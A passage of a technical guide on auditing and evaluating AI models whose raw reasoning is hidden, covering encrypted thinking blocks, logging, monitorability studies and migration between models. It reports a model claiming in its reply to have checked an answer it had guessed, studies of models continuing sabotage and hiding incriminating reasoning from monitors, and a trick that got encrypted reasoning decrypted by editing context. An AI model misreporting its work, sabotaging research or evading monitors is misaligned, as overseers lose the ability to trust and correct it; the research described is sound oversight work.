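| Number of reasoning tokens | Knows it | Receives it | Only if the developer logged it |

Anthropic's `display` setting lets a developer choose how much of the model's reasoning to see. Under `omitted`, the default on the company's newer models, the text field of the thinking block is empty. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening his own session logs to inspect the reasoning and finding a 600-character signature with no text. Under `summarized`, the developer gets a readable summary. Anthropic states that no setting returns the raw reasoning. The setting takes effect when the API returns a response, so a developer who turns summaries on after a complaint has none for the response that caused it.

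A different model from the one the shop chose writes the summary. Suppose the chosen model writes 600 tokens about the boots and the summary is 80 tokens long. If the summary leaves out the thirty-day limit, an auditor can't tell whether the chosen model ignored the limit or the summarizing model omitted it. The shop pays for all 600 tokens, so it can at least see how much is missing by comparing the billed number with the summary's length.

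Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). AWS told customers who wanted Claude 4's full reasoning to contact their account team, which suggests that exceptions were possible. On current models, Anthropic may also withhold part of the reasoning for safety reasons, in which case the response contains a separate `redacted_thinking` block with no readable text.

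Models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 can write a progress update before a tool call, saying what they have just found and what they will do next. They write it for the person watching, so it is not a sample of their reasoning. A beta setting, `display: "updates"`, returns a summary of each update and leaves the reasoning hidden. Under `summarized`, updates and reasoning both come back as text, and the developer can't tell them apart.

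An auditor can compare an update with the call that follows it. If the update mentions checking the delivery date and the next call is `start_return`, the mismatch deserves a closer look. A missing update means little, because the model can skip any of them, and Anthropic says it writes fewer at higher effort and in long chains of tool calls.

### What always-on reasoning adds for the provider

When a developer switches reasoning off on Claude Opus 5, the model produces no separate reasoning for anyone to read. Opus 5.5 removes that option, so Anthropic can inspect reasoning on many turns where there was none before. The developer receives more encrypted blocks and a larger token count, but has no more reasoning to read unless they also ask for summaries.

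OpenAI uses this kind of access to monitor its internal use of GPT-6 Astra and similar models in full, including their reasoning, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It has also added monitoring to every external use of Astra that involves tools, to detect misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that goes against what the model's developers or users intend. OpenAI describes this system as parallel to its internal one. If the shop ran its assistant on Astra, this external monitoring would cover the order lookups.

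That protects the shop against some serious failures, such as a model acting outside its authority. It probably wouldn't catch a wrongly refused return, because a miscounted delivery date is an ordinary mistake and the provider doesn't know the shop's policy. The shop still has to find such errors itself, with less information than the provider has.

The provider's copy may also be gone when someone asks for it. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 requires 30-day data retention. If a customer disputes a refund two months later, the shop may no longer be able to trace the complaint through Anthropic's records. If the shop has stored the encrypted block, it still has the full reasoning in a form that Anthropic's servers can decrypt. Storing the block doesn't give the auditor a right to see the reasoning, but it preserves the evidence in case Anthropic agrees to decrypt it.

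### Why Anthropic restricts reasoning blocks

Anthropic's main stated reason is to prevent distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to give it some of the same abilities. Reasoning is especially useful for this because it shows how the first model reached an answer. Anthropic says that distillers use thousands of fake accounts and that a model trained this way can gain abilities without the safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development.

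Encryption alone didn't keep reasoning blocks hidden. Anthropic found that someone could edit the conversation before a block and get Claude to decrypt it and print its contents. The company now uses several methods, which it calls preserved thinking, to tie each block to its original context.

When the shop sends a reasoning block back, the API checks that the system prompt, the tools and all earlier messages are the same as when the model wrote it. If the shop has corrected the delivery date in an old message, for example, the API rejects the request. The shop can instead have the API drop the affected block and every later one. The model then answers without that reasoning and may use many more output tokens redoing it.

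Anthropic's second reason for this check is to stop anyone from replaying reasoning produced under one set of instructions in a conversation with different, possibly hostile, instructions. The check is therefore meant to protect the safety of the conversation as well as prevent copying. For example, if a model reasoned about a refund under a shop's rules, an attacker should not be able to carry that reasoning into a conversation with different rules.

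A reasoning block can be read only by the model that wrote it and certain others, determined mostly by capability rather than release date. On Anthropic's own API, Fable 5.1 can read blocks from Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks later, but not the reverse. Fable 5.2 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2, can read blocks from many other models, but no other model can read theirs. A developer who moves a conversation from Fable 5.2 to a cheaper model therefore loses the earlier reasoning.

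Reasoning blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. Anthropic says this helps stop a leaked transcript from exposing private information in the reasoning. The restriction also makes it harder for distillers to move their transcripts to new accounts after a ban.

The account rule can mislead an auditor. A consultant might copy the shop's conversation into a separate account and ask Fable 5.2 to continue it. The API would drop the earlier reasoning and return an answer without an error. The consultant would then be testing the model without the reasoning it had when it spoke to the customer. Working in the shop's account or a linked one avoids this. The problem is harder for researchers who deliberately edit transcripts.

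The shop's code can also behave differently between accounts, because on some models the conversation check depends on when the account was created. According to Anthropic, in an older account the API notes a mismatch on Fable 5.1 but takes no action unless the request enables enforcement. An auditor trying to reproduce a fault therefore needs to know the account's age.

The risk of distillation is a good reason not to give raw reasoning to everyone who opens an account, but a weaker reason to withhold it from an auditor whose identity the provider has checked and who works under contract. A provider could let such an auditor read selected reasoning on its own premises, with no right to copy it. This would cost money and could expose customers' private information, but it would not release the large volume of text that distillation requires.

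### Asking the model to explain itself

A developer who can't read the reasoning might simply ask the model to write it into the reply. That can lead to the `reasoning_extraction` refusals mentioned earlier. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the wording that usually causes them, including:

- a scratchpad section that the model must fill in before it answers
- a field called `reasoning`, `thinking` or `trace` in JSON output or in a tool's arguments
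- a request for the model's private notes, or for a running log of its reasoning
- a request for the reasoning verbatim or in full

The wording that triggers a refusal may be in a tool description or the system prompt rather than in the customer's message. If the shop's `start_return` tool had a required `reasoning` field, an ordinary question about boots could be refused. Anthropic bills these refusals even when the model has produced no output. It recommends no other model to retry them on, so the shop has to change the wording.

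The model may still explain itself briefly, summarise what it did or fill in an `evidence` field like the one suggested earlier for `start_return`. For an audit, evidence is often more useful than a long account of the model's thinking. If the model writes "delivered 2 November, thirty-day window" in that field, the auditor can check the date against the database and the window against the policy. It is much harder to check whether a paragraph of deliberation produced the decision.

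The model's explanation can still misstate the reason for its decision. The model might refuse a return because of something else in the order record and then cite the thirty-day rule because it sounds acceptable. The auditor can establish whether the cited facts are true, but not whether the model based its decision on them.

### How OpenAI's rules compare

OpenAI's arrangement is similar. Its API doesn't return raw reasoning, and developers get a summary only if they request one with the `summary` parameter. OpenAI says organisations may have to verify their identity before using summaries with its latest models.

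Even then, the API may not return a summary. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, someone who appears to work for the company acknowledged that two older models, o3 and o3-pro, sometimes omitted it, particularly when a request included tools. According to the same reply, OpenAI had already improved summaries for GPT-5 models. The problem may no longer exist, but it would particularly affect an assistant that uses tools on every turn, so a developer should check how often summaries are missing before relying on them.

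OpenAI also removes old reasoning from a conversation when the developer switches to another model family, moves to a less capable model or reuses reasoning from another organisation. It too cites distillation as a reason. It keeps the reasoning if the developer moves to a more capable model in the same family and the other checks pass.

From GPT-6.2 on, the API also removes reasoning if the developer has inserted or edited earlier content, or if the `safety_identifier` (a code the developer sends to identify the end user) has changed. Leaving the code out of the first request and including it in the second counts as a change.

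If a conversation has been edited, Anthropic's API rejects the request by default, which breaks the application but exposes the fault. OpenAI's API removes the reasoning and processes the request anyway, so the shop finds out only if its program reads the `input_transformations` field in the response. Anthropic's API also counts deleting a whole message as an edit, whereas on OpenAI's API a deletion does not by itself cause later reasoning to be dropped, provided the other messages are unedited.

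Auditors can see far more of an open-weight model's reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the company's open-weight gpt-oss models provide their raw reasoning to whoever runs them, for analysis and safety research. OpenAI warns against showing this reasoning to end users, because it may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's instructions. A company running one of these models could log all of the reasoning for an auditor to read. An auditor of an application built on Google's Gemini should also establish whether the API returns raw reasoning or a summary, and what makes it discard reasoning from earlier turns.

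### What readable reasoning is worth

A model's reasoning can show an auditor things that its answer conceals. During training, Opus 5 guessed the answer to a folded-cube puzzle but said in its reply that it had checked. The guess was visible in its reasoning, but a person who read only the reply would have believed the claim.

In December 2025, OpenAI published 13 evaluations across 24 environments for measuring monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect a model's misconduct from what the monitor can observe. The monitor is usually another model that reads the first model's work. OpenAI found that monitoring the reasoning was far more effective than monitoring outputs alone. This supports giving someone access to the reasoning, but it doesn't show that a summary of the reasoning would work as well.

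A tester can check whether a model's reasoning reveals the cause of its answer by adding a hint to a question, seeing whether the hint changes the answer, and then looking for any mention of the hint in the reasoning. If the hint changes the answer but doesn't appear in the reasoning, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer.

The shop can do this with summaries. It could send the boots question 200 times with the normal order record and 200 times with an added note that this customer returns goods often. The shop's policy doesn't treat frequent returners differently. If the model refuses the return 10 times without the note and 50 times with it, the note caused about 40 refusals. If the summaries mention the note in 20 of the 50 refusals, they reveal its influence in at most about half of the refusals it caused. An auditor who searched the summaries for this kind of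 bias would miss the rest.

The test can't show whether the model or the summariser left the note out. This hardly matters to the shop, which can read only the summary. Comparing refusal rates is the more dependable method because it reveals the bias without access to the reasoning.

The amount of reasoning affects what a monitor can find. OpenAI tracked monitorability over the training of two models, o3 and GPT-5.1, and concluded that training hadn't materially reduced it. But on some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning, the reasoning got shorter during training and monitorability fell. A likely explanation is that a model has to write out the steps of a hard problem to solve it, but can settle the answer to an easy one before writing anything down.

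The shop's questions about returns need little reasoning, so an auditor may learn less from the model's reasoning on them than from its reasoning on a long programming task. Higher effort might produce more text, but the extra text might not contain the real reason for a decision.

### The fall in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported that monitorability was lower than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, Astra has more control over its reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's system card, which calls the decrease "substantial" and reports significantly lower monitorability at most output lengths.

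Astra's results were lower than Sol's at most of the reasoning lengths compared, so shorter reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

OpenAI says its evidence that models like Astra could escape its monitors comes largely from tests in which it told the model to try. It thinks the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

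The fall in monitorability makes those flags hard to interpret. If the system that raised them relied on the models' reasoning, fewer flags could mean that Astra behaved better, that its reasoning revealed less, or both. Evidence of the model's actions, such as files it deleted or payments it made, would help to separate these explanations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026, revised 9 September) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should weigh that absence alongside the limits of the company's monitoring.

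The fall affects developers too. A summary can't contain what the reasoning omits, so the shop's summaries from Astra could become less revealing even if the summariser works perfectly. OpenAI says it is still trying to preserve useful reasoning, but concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading it.

### What to log

An application can record almost everything except the model's reasoning. The shop should store these entries for every response, with a shared conversation number so that an auditor can put them in order.

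| Entry | What to record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings sent | The complete request, including instructions, messages, tools, effort, display and tool choice | What information and options the model had | Whether the model followed its instructions |
| Model version | The model requested and the model that answered | Which model produced the reply | Why it replied as it did |
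| Tool calls and results | Arguments, result, time, and whether the program ran or rejected the call | That the lookup ran and what it returned | Whether the model used the result |
| Reasoning-token count | The number for each response | Whether the model reasoned, and how much | What the reasoning contained |
| Reasoning block | The encrypted field and any summary | What the shop could read at the time | Whether the summary is complete |
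| Dropped blocks | The block's position and the API's reason for dropping it | Which earlier reasoning the model lacked | Whether the loss changed the answer |
| Approvals | The person, the time, the exact arguments and the material shown | That this person approved this action | Whether they read it carefully |

Some of these entries are easy to get wrong. Anthropic offers an option that retries a refused request on another model, so the shop may request Fable 5.1 and receive an answer from a substitute. For about an hour afterwards, the API can send later turns in that conversation straight to the substitute without the usual marker for a switch. According to Anthropic, the `model` field in the response names the model that answered, so the shop should log both that field and the model name in its own request.

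The effort level that OpenAI's API reports can also mislead an auditor. A developer can change the level partway through a conversation, but OpenAI explains that the response still reports the level from the request's main settings. The log must record the change, or an auditor will attribute a reply to the wrong level.

An empty entry for dropped blocks can also be misleading, because Anthropic's API lists them only if the request includes a beta header called `thinking-binding-controls-2026-08-01`. Without the header, the API can drop a block that the current model can't read and not report it. The log of settings shows whether the shop sent the header, and so whether an empty entry means that no blocks were dropped.

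The code that runs a tool should write that tool's entry, as with the lookup check described earlier. Each approval entry should also point to the tool call it allowed, so an auditor can confirm that the arguments match.

An outside auditor also needs some assurance that the shop hasn't rewritten the log. The program can give each entry a hash, a short code calculated from the entry and the previous entry's hash. Altering an old entry then changes every later hash. If the shop sends the latest hash to the auditor each day, it can't quietly revise entries from before that day. This doesn't prove that the entries were true or complete when the program wrote them.

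Since 14 October 2026, Anthropic has offered a beta export that sends traces of API requests to a developer's monitoring system in OpenTelemetry, a common format for such data. The API itself generates some of these traces, so the auditor can use them to look for requests missing from the shop's log.

All these records, including the encrypted blocks, can contain customers' data. The shop should restrict who can open the log, and it should delete entries once the period for complaints and legal claims has passed.

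The log would help an auditor examine a disputed refusal, such as one in which the assistant tells a customer on 21 November that the return window for order 4471 has closed. The settings show that the request included the thirty-day policy. The tool log shows that the lookup ran and returned a delivery date of 2 November, nineteen days earlier. The model that answered was the one requested, the API dropped no blocks, and the reasoning-token count is zero.

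The auditor can conclude that the refusal was wrong and that the model had the facts it needed. That rules out a failed lookup, a missing policy and lost reasoning as explanations. The zero count suggests that skipped reasoning may have contributed, but doesn't prove it. The shop could check this with the repeated-request test described earlier.

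## Testing a model whose reasoning cannot be switched off

A log can show that a shop's AI assistant refused a return without reasoning first, but not what it would have answered if it had reasoned. Evaluators answer such questions by changing one setting at a time. They run the same task with reasoning on and off, force or block a tool call, or write the start of the answer themselves. With Claude Fable 5.1, they can still block tool calls, but they cannot turn reasoning off, force a call, or write the start of the answer.

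Outside evaluators can still measure how often the customer version of such a model fails, but measuring what the model can do without writing out its reasoning is much harder. This matters for oversight because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning can miss whatever the model works out without writing it down.

### What each control isolates

If an evaluator runs the same 1,000 questions on one model with reasoning on and then off, only the reasoning setting changes, and the evaluator can compare the two answers to each question. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) does this for models that classify text as safe or unsafe. In one of its comparisons, reasoning corrected 705 items that the model had wrongly labelled unsafe, but made it label 63 other safe items unsafe. An average would show only the net improvement of 642.

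Comparing different models is a poor substitute for switching reasoning on and off within the same model. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored 49 models on emotional support conversations, including on whether they held back advice when they should. Comparisons between models had suggested that reasoning hurt performance. The team then ran a test that requires an off switch, turning reasoning on and off within 11 models, and found no significant decrease in any of them. The pooled change was +0.17 on a ten-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to +0.57, so the team retracted the earlier claim.

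Forcing a tool call lets an evaluator measure how well a model uses a tool separately from whether it chooses to use it. Suppose an evaluator asks the shop's assistant 1,000 questions that each need an order lookup. Under `auto`, the model looks up the order for 920 questions and answers 900 of them correctly. It skips the lookup for the other 80 and gets them all wrong. With the lookup forced, it answers 970 correctly, so 70 of the original 100 errors came from skipping the lookup. On Anthropic's models, forcing also removes the reasoning before the call, so the evaluator needs the three-condition test described earlier to separate the two effects.

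Prefilling lets an evaluator test a model from a chosen starting point. To test resistance to a harmful request, for example, the evaluator can write the first words of a compliant answer and see whether the model stops or continues. For a longer task, the evaluator can set the starting point by editing earlier turns to include actions the model never took.

### How much models can do without written reasoning

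One way to measure how much a model can do without written reasoning is to lengthen a task until the model fails. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models a set of keys, asked for a sum, and found the largest number of keys at which they were right at least 80% of the time. When large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 had to answer directly, they could not reach that accuracy with more than six keys. Written reasoning raised the limit considerably. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and performance on a short sum is weak evidence of how long a model could work on a programming task without writing anything down.

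In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) looked for reasoning that leaves no readable trace. They tested 13 models on 1,000 four-digit multiplications and 1,000 arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations. They switched reasoning off and, on models that allowed it, prefilled "Answer:" to make the model respond at once. They then compared results with and without filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, placed before the answer. The filler was the same for every problem, so it contained no information about the solution.

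Claude Opus 4.5 nevertheless improved with the filler, from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication. Several other models gained little or nothing, and GLM-5 showed no significant improvement on either task. The filler may have given the models that improved more room to compute, but that can't be the whole explanation, because in one test on the open-weight model Qwen3-235B, the filler still helped when the researchers prevented the filler from drawing on the question.

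The researchers also gave Opus 4.5 a hidden rule to reply "N/A" whenever the product was odd. To follow it, the model had to work out whether the product was odd before writing it. Filler raised the rate at which it followed the rule from 33.5% to 44.5% of the relevant cases, without making its multiplication worse. Filler did not significantly help with two harder rules. Baherwani and colleagues present this as evidence of an ability, not as evidence that models evade monitors in realistic work.

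Their study also shows how losing prefill can distort an evaluation. Even with the reasoning setting off, a model can work through a problem in its visible reply. When the researchers asked Opus 4.5 to write the counting filler itself, it reasoned in about 60% of its responses. They discarded those, and the rest scored 67.4% on arithmetic. When they prefilled the answer, almost no responses contained reasoning, and the score was 57.0%. The higher score was misleading because the model had reasoned more often on hard problems, so discarding those responses left mostly easier problems.

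Claude Opus 4.6 accepts `disabled` but rejects prefill, so the researchers could not make the same correction. Filler appeared to raise its arithmetic score from 61.7% to 91.7%. But when asked to count, Opus 4.6 reasoned in about 90% of its responses, leaving only about 100 of the 1,000 problems answered without reasoning. The results therefore don't show how much of the gain is real. This part of the experiment was already unreliable before Anthropic removed the `disabled` option from any Opus model.

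### Continuing from someone else's work

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied sabotage by giving models invented histories. In its paper *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, models acted as research agents inside an AI company across 297 scenarios. No model sabotaged the research unprompted. In a second test, another model wrote the start of a sabotage attempt, including reasoning and actions. AISI cut this history off at various points and had the tested model continue it.

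Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7. AISI also compared each model's reasoning with what it told the user. When the history contained reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage, the two disagreed in 65% of cases for Mythos Preview, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI does not know why Mythos Preview differed so much.

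AISI worked with Anthropic to test pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. An outsider with an ordinary account would find the second test hard to reproduce on Fable 5.2. The outsider can write an invented action into the history, but can't create a valid reasoning block to go with it, because Anthropic encrypts those blocks. The outsider could put the invented reasoning in ordinary text, but the model may treat it differently from its own reasoning. The outsider also can't keep a reasoning block from a real conversation while changing what came before it.

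Tests that use invented histories were already imperfect. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues point out in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that many alignment and jailbreaking tests would be less valid if models could recognise inserted or edited text. AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked. Whether a model continues a sabotage attempt in such a test or refuses, it might therefore behave differently in real work.

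### What outside evaluators can still do

For each lost control there is a partial replacement:

| Setting the model rejects | What evaluators used it for | Closest replacement | What the replacement misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | Measuring what reasoning contributes | Compare effort levels, or use a model that still has the switch | The same model with no reasoning |
| Forced tool call | Separating choosing a tool from using it | Put the tool's result in the message | Whether the model would have written the right arguments |
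| Prefilled answer | Starting the model in a chosen state | Put the text in an earlier turn | Whether the model would continue its own half-finished answer |
| Edited history before a reasoning block | Testing whether an earlier event changed later conduct | Edit the history and drop the block | The effect of the edit with the reasoning kept |

Effort is the easiest setting to vary. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 let developers change it partway through a conversation, so an evaluator could run the boots conversation until the model has the delivery date, then continue one copy at `low` and another at `max`. Because both copies share the same history, differences that persist over many repeats come from the effort level.

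But the model may still reason at `low` effort. Effort also affects how much the model checks, so a worse answer could be due to a skipped lookup. Looking only at turns the model answered without reasoning doesn't solve the problem either, because those turns tend to be easy.

Suppose a test contains 600 easy questions and 400 hard ones. Without reasoning, the model would get 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right, or 66% overall. At `low`, it skips reasoning on 500 easy questions and 50 hard ones. If its success rates are the same on those, it gets 465 of the 550 right, or about 85%. An evaluator who took that as the model's score without reasoning would overestimate the score by almost 19 points. Baherwani and colleagues had the same selection problem with Opus 4.6.

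Repeating one question many times keeps the difficulty constant, as in the boots test described earlier. This works only if the model sometimes reasons about that question and sometimes doesn't. If a hard question always triggers reasoning, repeating it won't show the evaluator how the model would do without reasoning.

An evaluator can also change the tools or information a model receives instead of its settings. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) varied how many tools Claude Sonnet 4.6 could choose from. The model picked the right tool 93.1% of the time when the number shown depended on the request, and 87.1% when it always saw five. On requests of medium difficulty, where the right tool was on the list but not at the top, the rates were 76.8% and 60.9%. This kind of test doesn't require a forced call, but it measures how well the model chooses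 a tool, not how well it uses one.

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a customer survey with an impossibly narrow margin of error and varied the information around it. When the models reviewed the claim alone, they identified the fault at least 95% of the time. When the same kind of claim appeared in a discussion among four sources, it influenced their estimates almost as much as a valid one. This comparison, which required no special settings, shows that the models often didn't use an ability they had. The researchers also checked the models' reasoning for signs that they had noticed the fault, but had to leave out GPT-5.4 because its API does not return the raw reasoning.

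An evaluator can test whether a later answer depends on earlier reasoning by making a trivial edit near the start of a conversation, such as changing a greeting, and having the API drop the reasoning blocks that follow. An older account is useful for this test on Fable 5.1 because the API keeps those blocks by default after an edit. The evaluator can therefore send the same edited conversation with and without the blocks, which would isolate the effect of losing them. The test doesn't show what the model would do with no reasoning at all, because it can still do new reasoning before it answers.

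### Older models, open-weight models and special access

Evaluators can still study Claude Opus 5 with and without reasoning, but the results may not apply to Opus 5.5, which was trained differently. Anthropic also retires older models. It retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, a year after the date in its model name, but says researchers can ask to keep using it through its External Researcher Access Program.

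Open-weight models let an evaluator control everything, including the text of the reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen3 family has an on/off switch for reasoning, which makes it a common choice for safety comparisons. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested four small Qwen3 models, and all four gave more unsafe answers with reasoning on:

| Qwen3 model size | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on |
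|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The difference for the largest of these was just short of statistical significance. Still, these results don't show that reasoning makes models less safe in general. *SafeRBench* (2025) used the same switch and found that reasoning increased risk in the smallest Qwen3 model, reduced it in mid-sized ones and increased it again in the 235-billion-parameter model. If the effect changes direction within one family, an evaluator can't use Qwen3 to predict what reasoning does in Fable 5.2.

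The same open-weight model can give different results depending on who runs it. On the same multiplication problems, Baherwani and colleagues measured 90.6% when they ran Qwen3.5-397B themselves and 99.3% when they used a hosting service.

The best substitute would be for providers to let evaluators, but not the public, run the current model with reasoning off or supply it with invented reasoning. Anthropic already treats some customers differently. According to its migration guide, Mythos 5.1 has the same capabilities as Fable 5.1 but doesn't check whether earlier messages have changed, so approved customers can edit a conversation and keep its reasoning blocks. They still can't switch reasoning off, force a tool call or prefill an answer.

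Confidentiality can be another obstacle. Evaluators often keep test questions secret so that providers can't train on them. Anthropic retains data from Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 for 30 days unless it authorises an exception, so an evaluator may have to leave the questions on Anthropic's servers.

### The case for testing the model as sold

If no customer can run Fable 5.2 without reasoning, it is reasonable to ask why anyone should test it that way. The results could even mislead buyers. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, was easier to attack in Anthropic's computer-use tests with reasoning off. Buyers need to know that because a developer might turn reasoning off. If developers couldn't, the result would describe a risk from a setting that no customer could choose.

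Removing settings also leaves fewer combinations to test. Opus 5 has five effort levels with reasoning on and three with it off, which, with four values of tool choice, make up to 32 combinations. Fable 5.1 has five effort levels and accepts two values of tool choice, which make 10. An evaluator with a fixed budget can test each of the 10 about three times as thoroughly, and is less likely to miss a dangerous combination.

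This is a strong argument for safety tests that measure how often the product fails. Tests of the product as sold can show how often Fable 5.2 skips a required lookup, follows an instruction hidden in a web page or wrongly refuses a return. They also allow a fair comparison with a competitor's product for the same job.

One weakness in the argument is that a model with adaptive reasoning still answers some requests without reasoning. Users receive these answers, but evaluators can no longer produce them on demand. If the model skips reasoning on 2% of turns, collecting 300 such turns takes about 15,000 requests. With an off switch, it would take only 300, although these would include questions on which the model would normally reason.

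Testing the product as sold also can't show whether its good behavior depends on its reasoning. If Fable 5.2 refuses a harmful request, it might have refused without reasoning too. This matters if the reasoning fails in some unusual case, or if the provider later trains the model to reason less. Such tests also can't show how complex a plan the model could form without writing it down, which a company needs to know before it relies on a monitor that reads the model's reasoning.

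Only the provider can answer these questions directly for a model like Fable 5.2, by running it internally with the settings customers have lost. The provider could publish scores with and without reasoning for each release, or let an outside institute run the comparison. Information about the model's design would also help. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to calculate how many sequential steps of computation a model can perform before it has to write something a person can read. The organisation wants AI companies to disclose how far their designs allow such hidden reasoning. The calculation would roughly measure how much a model could work out unseen, but not what it actually does with that capacity.

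## Deciding whether to adopt a model without these controls

Before moving to a model that rejects these controls, a developer needs to know what each setting did in the application and whether something else can do the same job. If a setting only fixed the output format or saved money, the new model usually has a substitute. If the application relied on a forced call to make sure an action happened, its own code has to trigger that action instead.

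Staying on an older model postpones this work, but Anthropic commits to keeping each new model available for only a year. Gateways and automatic fallbacks can also change which settings apply before then. The EU AI Act doesn't require either control, but it does require some results that the controls helped achieve.

### Listing and sorting the uses

A lender might have a support assistant that must check a policy database before every answer on eligibility. A customer might ask, "I've been self-employed for fourteen months. Can I get the car loan?" The assistant runs on Claude Opus 5 with reasoning off. The lender's program forces a call to `search_policy`, then sets tool choice back to `auto` for the answer. The lender is considering Claude Opus 5.5, which rejects requests that turn reasoning off or force a tool call.

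The lender should first find every request that uses either setting. Searching its code could miss settings that a framework or gateway adds, so the lender should also inspect the requests that leave its servers. To find forgotten programs, it can export its usage from Anthropic's console, broken down by model and API key. Anthropic also offers a migration command in Claude Code that rewrites rejected settings and lists what to verify by hand, but the lender still has to work out why each setting was there.

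It can then sort the uses by purpose:

| Use | Setting on Opus 5 | Purpose | Replacement on Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label finished conversations by topic | Forced `record_topic` | Format | JSON outputs |
| Keep routine replies cheap | Reasoning off | Cost | `low` effort |
| Check the policy before an eligibility answer | Forced `search_policy` | Mandatory action | The program fetches the policy |
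| Write a closing message without using tools | `none` | Prohibition | None needed |
| Submit applications only with staff approval | Approval check in the program | Prohibition | None needed |
| Show a complaints reviewer that a policy check took place | Log of the forced call | Evidence | Log from the policy database |

The two prohibitions, the tool definitions and the strict schemas transfer unchanged. The labels and the cheap replies need only a change of settings. Only the policy check now needs enforcement in the application. The evidence may even improve, because the database's log shows what the search returned, while a forced call shows only that the model requested a search.

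### Replacing the forced search

If the lender files its rules by loan, its program doesn't have to write search queries. When a customer opens the chat from the car loan page, the program fetches the current car loan rules and adds them to the customer's message, marked as data. If it isn't clear which loan the customer means, the program shows a menu and sends nothing to the model until the customer chooses.

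The program should do this on every turn, so that it never has to identify which messages concern eligibility. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a reference page that compares current models. At that price, adding 800 tokens of rules to 100,000 turns would cost $320.

If the database doesn't respond, the program should pass the customer to a member of staff. The lender can test this by disconnecting the database and confirming that no answer reaches the customer.

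The model can still misapply rules that are in its context. Suppose the car loan requires two years of accounts, or one year if the applicant previously worked in the same trade. The model might refuse the customer for having only fourteen months of accounts, without asking about earlier work. Forcing a search did not prevent this mistake either. Opus 5.5 can at least reason about the exception before it answers, which Opus 5 could not do with reasoning off.

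### Setting the threshold before the test

The lender should decide what it will accept before it sees any results. One requirement is that no customer receives an eligibility answer unless the program has fetched the rules. The code is supposed to guarantee this, so even one failure is a bug to fix.

Wrong answers need a numerical limit, and the fairest comparison is with the assistant the lender already runs. Suppose the lender decides in advance to accept a rise in the error rate of at most half a percentage point. It then gives both versions 1,200 saved questions with known answers:

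| | Opus 5.5 right | Opus 5.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 right | 1,167 | 9 |
| Opus 5 wrong | 15 | 9 |

The old version gets 24 questions wrong (2%) and the new one 18 (1.5%). Only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong matter for the comparison, and there are also 24 of these. The 95% confidence interval for the change in error rate runs from a fall of about 1.3 percentage points to a rise of about 0.3. The new version therefore passes, although the test doesn't show that it is better.

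The overall error rate can fall while one kind of error becomes more common. If 7 of the new version's 18 errors are cases where it tells customers they qualify when they don't, compared with 2 before, more people will apply for loans they can't get. The lender should set a separate limit for that error, and it might reject the new version for exceeding that limit despite the lower total.

The lender also turned reasoning off to save money, so it needs a limit on cost. On Opus 5, a 40-token search call and a 150-token answer cost 0.475 cents at $25 per million output tokens. Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million and no longer has to write the search call, so the same money covers the answer and about 87 tokens of reasoning. If the model uses more reasoning than that on average, the lender's output costs will rise.

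### Migrating, staying, splitting or switching

If the substitutes pass, the lender should migrate. If they fail in a way that could harm customers, the lender can reasonably stay on Opus 5 while it fixes them, as long as it sets a date for trying again.

Splitting the work between two models suits tasks that don't share a conversation. The lender could move its customers to Opus 5.5 and run the nightly labelling on Claude Haiku 5.5, which still accepts forced tool calls. It would then have two models to test and two retirement dates to track. Splitting a single conversation is riskier because the second model may not be able to read the first one's reasoning.

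Switching provider may restore the controls only temporarily. GPT-6 Sol accepts the reasoning level `none`, but OpenAI removed it from GPT-6.1 Sol, and the community tracker endoflife.date dates GPT-6.2 Sol to 17 November 2026. A lender that moves to OpenAI for this setting is therefore choosing a model that already has successors.

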